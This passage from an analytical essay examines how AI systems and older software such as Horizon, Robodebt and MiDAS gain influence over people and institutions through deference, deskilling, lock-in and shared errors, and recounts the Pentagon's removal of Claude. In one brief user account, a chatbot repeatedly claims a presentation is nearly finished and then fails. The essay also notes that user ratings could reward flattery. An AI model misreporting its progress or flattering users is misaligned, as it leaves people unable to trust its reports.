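When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. A single conversation probably matters little in the long run, but many people talk to a chatbot every day.

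These AI models were also following instructions to persuade, so the experiments show what people can use them to do. It is less clear how much a chatbot sways people when it is only answering their questions. People seem to be more guarded when they know that somebody is trying to change their mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, even though 95.7 per cent of its claims scored above the study's accuracy threshold. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that merely labelling a message as AI-generated weakens it. If people are resisting the intent to persuade rather than the use of AI, a chatbot with no such intent may meet less resistance.

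### Deference in ordinary conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the puzzles and policies that people respond to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what people bring to a chatbot themselves, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

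The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might weaken someone's control over their own life: by distorting their picture of reality, by replacing their moral judgements, or by taking over actions that ought to express their values. A small AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each danger in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make these dangers worse, including whether users treated the assistant as an authority and whether they had come to depend on it.

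Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

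In the clearest cases of deference, users called the assistant "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. More commonly, users treated it as an expert or mentor. Others asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, sent them almost word for word, and came back for the next one. Some later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me". The most dependent users consulted the assistant before doing almost anything, and one asked whether to shower or eat first.

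Users mostly asked for this guidance and rarely objected when they got it. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally reward flattery.

The rates are rough. On a test set, the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is good agreement for common categories but less reassuring for very rare ones, because wrongly rating 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for most of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, since the screening missed roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases in testing, and the researchers could see harm only if users mentioned it in the same conversation. They found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations,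 and signs of actions that did not reflect the user's values in 0.018 per cent.

Deference may also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a doctor, whose patients depend on her knowledge and her control of prescriptions. Whether that dependence harms them depends on how well she serves their interests, and medical training and ethical rules are meant to ensure that she serves them well.

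### Using AI without trusting it

Trust seems not to be the only way AI gains influence, because many people use it regularly without being willing to trust it. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. They found that 66 per cent used AI regularly, while only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Trust and use did go together to some extent, as people in emerging economies reported more of both than people in advanced ones.

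Trends in the United States are similar. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34 per cent. In both years, about half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Their concern evidently did not stop ChatGPT use from growing, though concern is not quite the same as distrust, since someone can believe a chatbot's answers and still worry about jobs.

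People can use AI without trusting it if they check its output, but many do not. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes. Employees who relied on unchecked output were trusting AI in practice, whatever general attitude they reported. Stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to how much influence a system has.

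Beacock and colleagues, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to write it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life. A medical student got a wrong figure when he asked for investment advice, but he was no more cautious afterwards. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

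The study included only people who already used chatbots every day, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience. It shows that people can keep using chatbots without trusting them, but not how often this happens. Regular use is also different from dependence, and none of these surveys measured how much worse off people would be if they lost their chatbot. Many of the 51 participants did fear that they could become dependent on AI over time, or that it was already eroding some of their abilities. One American, who was delighted with how much AI helped him analyse data at work, said he had recently had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

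## How do the alternatives to a system disappear?

The American who stopped himself from asking a chatbot for a simple sum could still do the sum, but institutions can lose their alternatives more thoroughly. The benefits agency lost most of its alternatives when it dismissed thirty-four assessors. Alternatives can also disappear gradually, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Staff leave

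At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the common advice to keep a "human in the loop" "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The advice is to have a person check or approve what an AI system does, but Rojas said the department no longer had the resources after cutbacks. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

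The benefits agency bought a model and then dismissed staff. At the Department of Agriculture the cuts came first, and Rojas wants AI to fill the gap. Either way, returning to human work means hiring again. But experienced staff at the benefits agency had a few months to compare the model's output with their own judgement, and an institution that loses its people first doesn't get that chance.

Rojas set the conditions that AI agents have minimal privileges and run without a person involved only where an agency had analysed its networks and managed its risks well. He also wanted continuous monitoring of networks and tools. Monitoring could catch an agent that connects to a system it isn't authorised to use, but it is much less likely to catch one that uses only authorised systems and makes an error in a report.

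This is one official's view, and Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop at the same event. The first official's view shows how a staff shortage can become an argument for dropping human checks, but not how many departments have dropped them.

Small savings of time could have a similar effect. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week. At that rate, twenty people would together save forty hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. A manager short of money could then leave one post in twenty unfilled without anyone having decided to give up the old way of working.

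### Do skills fade?

The people who stay may get worse at working unaided, a loss that researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

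*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used it performed without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

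The study also shows how an institution could misjudge its need for AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the tool and 22.4 per cent of those without it in the same months. Both rates were below the 28.4 per cent they found before the tool arrived, although the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant after adjustment. A hospital that began keeping records only after it bought the tool would see only that doctors found more adenomas with it than without it, and might conclude that it could not do without AI.

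The fall may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which would also happen if those early rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

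Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time in which to lose a skill these doctors had practised for 27.6 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. If so, their performance may recover more easily than if they had lost the skill itself.

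A later Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

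| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. The decline may therefore disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

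However, the trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who rely on AI. The tool did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

Other studies are also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

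In colonoscopy, then, a temporary lapse in skill looks more likely than a lasting loss. A lapse still matters if the tool fails suddenly, because the hospital has to rely on its doctors before their skills have recovered. These doctors also kept doing colonoscopies throughout, whereas an assessor who has left the benefits agency gets no practice.

### Work built around one product

An institution can keep its staff and their skills and still find it hard to change supplier. Michael Garland, a US government procurement lawyer, argues that owning data is different from being able to use it. Documents and chat records move easily between suppliers. But an agency may also have a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the agency's own material), embeddings (lists of numbers that represent documents so that a search tool can find passages with similar meanings), and agents configured for one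 company's tools. Garland says these are tied to the supplier's infrastructure, and compares them to car parts that fit only one chassis.

An agency that leaves an AI system doesn't necessarily lose everything it built the system to do. If it kept its documents, it can compute new embeddings with another model, and if it kept its training examples, it can use them to fine-tune a replacement. It would have to pay for this work and then test whether the new system made acceptable decisions. The switching cost therefore depends a good deal on which records the agency kept.

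Stored memory can have a similar effect. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies Emerson's theory to assistants that keep a full history of conversations their users mostly forget. It argues that this creates an imbalance of power whatever anyone intends. In one example, a customer disputes a refused loan and the company produces archived conversations as evidence, but the customer has no comparable record. Someone who leaves an assistant after several years also has to start again with one that knows nothing about her. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often stored memory keeps people from leaving.

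Garland predicts that users' attachment to friendly chatbots will make agencies reluctant to switch as well. So far this is only a prediction.

The computers a model runs on can also limit the alternatives. *The UK's AI Sovereignty Problem Goes Deeper Than Which Model You Buy* (2026), by the consultancy Cognizant, describes an attempt to run GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, on infrastructure outside Google's, where it reportedly cost more to run and responded more slowly. Cognizant promotes its own framework for public AI infrastructure, so it has an interest in reporting such problems, but the difficulty is plausible for software that a company developed on its own machines.

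### A dollar per agency

Low introductory prices can bring many institutions to this position at once. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, made deals under its OneGov programme. The deals gave the whole executive branch access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1 each per agency, and to Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

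The General Services Administration said that 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through OneGov by May 2026. Garland notes that this is somewhat more than the estimated size of the entire federal workforce. The figure counts everyone with access, including many who may rarely use the tools, so it doesn't measure dependence on them.

Garland worries about what happens when the cheap deals end. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract for Microsoft software worth $930 million a year, which he attributes to some thirty years of lock-in. He also cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing infrastructure. That is about twice the size of the world market for business software. AI prices may not follow Microsoft's, but companies that need so much revenue are unlikely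 to keep charging a dollar for long.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, filed formal protests against the deals, which he called "100% designed to get people locked in". The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on lock-in.

The scope of the deals supports his case. They cover the companies' own chat products but generally leave out the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's software send requests to a model. An agency with API access to several companies' models can build one tool and choose which model answers each request. Without that access, staff get used to each company's product and have to be retrained when the agency switches.

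*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the US government's AI deals to an earlier free offer from Microsoft. In response to a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Dudley treats the episode as a warning that nothing is really free.

There is a better estimate of what weak competition costs in cloud computing, where customers rent computers and storage from large suppliers. Computer Weekly's *UK reliance on US big tech companies is ‘national security risk’* cites an estimate by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, that the UK could be paying up to £500 million a year more for cloud services than it would in a more competitive market. Nobody yet knows whether weak competition will make customers pay more for AI models too.

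But OneGov also gave agencies access to three rival products at the same time. An agency that tries all three can more easily leave any one of them than an agency with a single supplier can. The deals may therefore do less to tie the government to one company than to make all its agencies build AI into their work.

### When the alternatives share the same faults

A rival system is a poor alternative if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 1 good applicant in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 good applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If they all use the same model, they will all refuse the same 1 in 10, and trying another of the three won't help those applicants.

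Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates, and each firm uses a ranking that contains some errors. If all the firms share one ranking, the later firms repeat the first firm's errors as they choose from the candidates who are left. A separate ranking would add new information, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Yet each firm may do best for itself by using the more accurate shared ranking, so all of them can end up adopting it and hiring worse people overall, even when the ranking has not malfunctioned.

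Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

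Some of this agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. But an institution that switches to the best available rival may still get many of the same mistakes.

Competing systems can also become unavailable at the same time. In November 2026, the UK Cabinet Office found that ten of eleven AI tools used models from US firms. An earlier news report, *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, traced the government's Humphrey tools to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Having three suppliers offers some protection if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but much less if the US government restricts all three.

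Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes a US order to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A House of Commons committee cited this case in July, along with later limits on access to OpenAI's latest models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British department that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI as its fallback could have found the newest models of both companies restricted within months.

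Officials may not know how much they depend on their suppliers. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, says that Amazon and Microsoft account for as much as 80 per cent of the cloud services the government buys, and that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence".

### Changing models and going back to people

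Competition can restore some of these alternatives. Several companies now sell models of similar quality, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by months rather than years. A government department that hosts its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the company that made it withdraws its online service. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, discusses self-hosting in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*.

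The British government is also paying for alternatives. In December 2026 it announced the first two contracts in a £180 million programme for British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. UA.News' *Brytyjskie startupy zdobyły pierwsze kontrakty AI za 5,1 mln funtów*, citing City A.M., reports that they are worth £5.1 million together. Arondite's contract is meant to let the armed forces switch between suppliers' models without replacing the underlying infrastructure. Doubleword has 18 months to halve the cost of running AI models on British computers. These are still plans, and the sums are small compared with the roughly £1 billion the government spends on cloud services each year.

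All of this reduces dependence on a particular model, but it does much less to reduce dependence on AI in general. Rebuilding the benefits agency's department would cost 12 million on the earlier figures, whereas installing a rival model might cost 400,000. With a good rival available, the agency could quickly drop a model that had started to make expensive mistakes, but it would still have only six assessors. It might even keep fewer, since managers would no longer need people as insurance against the failure of one supplier.

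Higher prices could reduce dependence on AI itself by making human work more competitive, but the effect depends on when prices rise. If AI becomes expensive while the forty assessors are still there, the agency may use the model for simple claims and keep people for the rest. If AI stays almost free until they have left, a later price rise will mostly just increase the agency's bills. Cheaper AI has the opposite effect, even when the aim is independence from foreign suppliers. If Doubleword does halve the cost of running models on British computers, the government will find it easier to do without American suppliers, but it will also struggle more to justify paying people to do the same work.

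## Have systems with no goals held this kind of influence before?

Older software is a fairly clean test of whether influence needs a motive. Nobody thinks the accounting and debt-collection programs of the 2000s and 2010s wanted anything, so if they changed what institutions did, the reason must be how people used and trusted them. Two such programs, in Britain and Australia, led to public inquiries that could compel evidence and revealed a good deal about what officials knew at the time. A third, in Michigan, has a measured error rate.

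### Horizon's missing money

The UK Post Office relies on postmasters, who run branches under contract. Between 1999 and early 2002, it installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by what is now Fujitsu, in every branch. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the postmaster to make up the difference.

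Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 a postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was transferring £8,000 when her screen froze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made her accounts appear £24,000 short. She had a clue to what had happened, but other postmasters saw only an unexplained gap.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, the Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013 for theft, fraud and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on Horizon. The Inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 went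 to prison. Thousands of others were never charged but had to cover losses that had not occurred. By mid-2025 about 10,000 claimants were eligible for the compensation schemes. Families attribute 13 suicides to the affair, a link that Williams could not confirm but called a real possibility.

The Post Office depended on Horizon to work out what its branches owed, because every branch kept its accounts on the system. Postmasters were in a worse position because they had no separate accounts to compare with Horizon's, and the records that might have revealed a fault belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

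### The computer is presumed to be right

The courts could have demanded proof that Horizon worked. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have instead presumed that the computer was working. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was sound.

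This rule requires the accused to find the first piece of evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* sets out the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the Law Commission made a "colossal" mistake by assuming that most computer errors are either visible to operators or caused by them. On that assumption, a postmaster who cannot point to a fault has probably made a mistake or taken the money. But the Post Office knew of faults that no postmaster could have seen, and it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

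Computer Weekly found that the Post Office had also wanted the old rule dropped and wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 to say so. Prosecutions based on Horizon began in 2000, the year the new rule took effect.

Courts weighed Horizon's figures and believed them less often than the number of convictions suggests. Williams has little doubt that many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting on their lawyers' advice, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. Some of them may have been sure that Horizon was wrong but seen no way to prove it. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted, many because the judge directed an acquittal.

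### Twenty years of complaints

Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. In 2009, Computer Weekly published seven of their stories, and the postmasters formed a campaign group. The Post Office later brought in the forensic investigators Second Sight and dismissed them in 2015. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

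About 555 of them sued together, and in 2019 they won. Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could create false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's refusal to accept this to maintaining that the Earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021. In 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, which was unprecedented.

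A group of postmasters large enough to pay for a long lawsuit finally broke Horizon's hold, in a court that could make the Post Office and Fujitsu produce their records. Individual postmasters had been making much the same complaint for nearly two decades. Post Office branches still use a version of Horizon, and Williams doubts that it is as robust as he first assumed.

The legal presumption has also proved hard to remove. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025, but warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down. Computer records now appear in a great many prosecutions, including those for driving offences, so the risk of delay is real. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records peers still pressing for change in the House of Lords that March. After meeting the minister, one peer believed she intended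 to deal with the problem through court procedure rules instead of legislation.

In the same debate, Lord Beamish described the first appeal against a conviction involving Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. The Post Office is opposing the appeal, which Lord Beamish sees as a repeat of the old argument that the computer cannot be wrong.

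### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held mostly annual figures. The Department of Human Services divided each person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she claims. The system averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income over the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, and the system calculates a debt.

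The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff had generally treated the result as a reason to look further, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt the department left that work to the recipients. Those who disputed the figure had to find payslips or bank statements that might be several years old, and if a recipient did not reply, the averaged figure could stand. The scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak, whereas staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year.

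According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention this, and projected savings of more than A$1 billion. Once those savings were in the budget, the government depended on the scheme largely regardless of whether it was accurate. Going back to checking with employers would have taken far more staff and left a shortfall in the budget.

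Recipients could appeal, and some won. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not learn of them. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

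### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer, it could record a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of these findings with no human involvement, and 85 per cent of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. But an error rate of 44 per cent suggests that staff often went along with the system, perhaps through automation bias, or had too little time or information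 to do otherwise.

The agency depended on MiDAS to process cases that its reduced staff could not have handled, and it trusted the system enough to impose penalties that nobody had reviewed. Claimants who never saw the questionnaire had no chance to correct the record. Fully automatic findings stopped in August 2015, a few months after some claimants sued.

### Did the officials do it?

Many people would say software is the wrong thing to blame. Hobby and Yerby argue in *Learning lessons from the past* that the Post Office's culture and the actions of its people, rather than faults in the system, caused the Horizon scandal. The Post Office now says something similar. In *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair says that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm.

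Much evidence supports this view. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office staff, some of them senior, knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In Australia, officials had the legal advice and a reason to ignore it. Michigan's agency gained from its mistakes, since its penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in roughly five years. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that the legal presumption makes the decision-makers more culpable, because they knew or should have known how harshly it would treat defendants.

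But these facts mostly explain why the errors went uncorrected for so long, not why the Post Office pursued one postmaster and left another alone. Nobody there chose which branches would have a false shortfall. If Horizon had not shown one at a particular branch, its postmaster would probably have kept the business. The software therefore affected what the Post Office did, which is all that influence requires. Who should be held responsible and who held the power are separate questions.

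Robodebt fits the objection better. Officials chose the averaging rule, and a clerk with a calculator could have applied it and got the same wrong debts. The system followed the rule correctly. It mainly added scale, because no department could have afforded enough clerks to send 20,000 letters a week.

Many people with nothing to hide also deferred to these systems. The postmasters themselves are the clearest example. The Inquiry describes how postmasters faced with shortfalls might suspect their employees, or even family members who helped in the branch. They had good reason to want Horizon to be wrong, yet some believed it over people they knew well. Jurors had no stake in the Post Office's reputation. The prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland worked for other organisations, though how much they knew about the faults is a separate question.

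In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, reported in 2017 that Robodebt's debts were accurate given the information the department had. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal problems. Robodebt therefore involved both deceit and deference, as the Post Office's trials often did. An organisation that hides a fault in its software needs other people to assume that the software works, and most people were willing to.

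It is still unclear how far good faith extended inside the Post Office. Williams has promised detailed findings on who knew what in the later volumes of his report, but in July 2026 he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that those volumes were still some months from ready. The findings could strengthen the case against particular managers, but they are unlikely to change much of what is known about the jurors or the postmasters.

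### Programs that could not answer back

These cases show that a system without any goal can do great harm through its influence. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because they come from inquiries into disasters. An accounting system that people rightly trusted for twenty years would not have prompted an inquiry.

Earlier systems such as Horizon are also a limited guide to systems that converse. Horizon produced figures but could not explain them. A postmaster who asked a modern chatbot where the £24,000 had gone would get an explanation, which might lead her to the fault or persuade her that she had miscounted. In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asked how the legal profession would learn to deal with information that "seems plausible but is false". Horizon's false shortfalls were plausible mainly because people trusted computers, whereas a chatbot can also give arguments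 for a false claim.

None of the three programs could do anything to protect its position, either. When Second Sight began investigating, Horizon kept adding up transactions, and all the resistance came from people. A system that can plan might behave differently under investigation, but these cases provide no evidence of whether it would.

The remedies may not work for AI systems either. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so once that rule was rejected, the government could identify the debts based on it and refund them together. A language model may handle two similar claims differently, so proving that it was wrong about one claimant may do little to help the next. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, sent to the Ministry of Justice by academics, argues that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are outdated because criminal justice now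 uses probabilistic AI models. Such a model can work as designed and still be wrong about one person in ten. Restoring section 69 would help a defendant whose accuser's software had a bug, but it might not help one whom a properly working model had misjudged.

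## What happened when people tried to remove an AI system they relied on?

An institution can learn how much it depends on a system by trying to remove it. Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS were older programs. The clearest test so far with a language model took place at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department set out to remove Anthropic's Claude in February 2026 and said in October that it had finished.

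### Two limits on use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

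On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened either to declare it a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon can use the "supply chain risk" label to exclude suppliers who could sabotage its systems, and normally keeps it for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Invoking the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

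Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and promised a "seamless transition" to another supplier. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Sources differ on when the designation became formal. Hegseth's letter is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives 5 March, the day an official confirmed the notice to Bloomberg. The memo CBS News obtained is dated 6 March, though the court gives its date as 5 March. In it, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products.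 She would consider exemptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists".

### What the military stood to lose

Manson and Eastland, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, reported that until recently Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The military used Claude in systems including the Maven Smart System, a platform from the technology company Palantir that organises intelligence. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

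Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Human analysts could take the job back, but not at that speed, and the country was at war.

According to a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March, Maven included prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers would also lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said some staff had already gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

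The staff had also come to trust Claude. An IT contractor said the department's career IT people hated the order because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A replacement can match Claude on every test and still be unfamiliar to the officers who have to act on its answers, so the IT staff would have to repeat some of the work of getting them comfortable with it.

Estimates of how long this would take varied. Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only "months". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was more cautious than Hegseth. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," he said, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts*.

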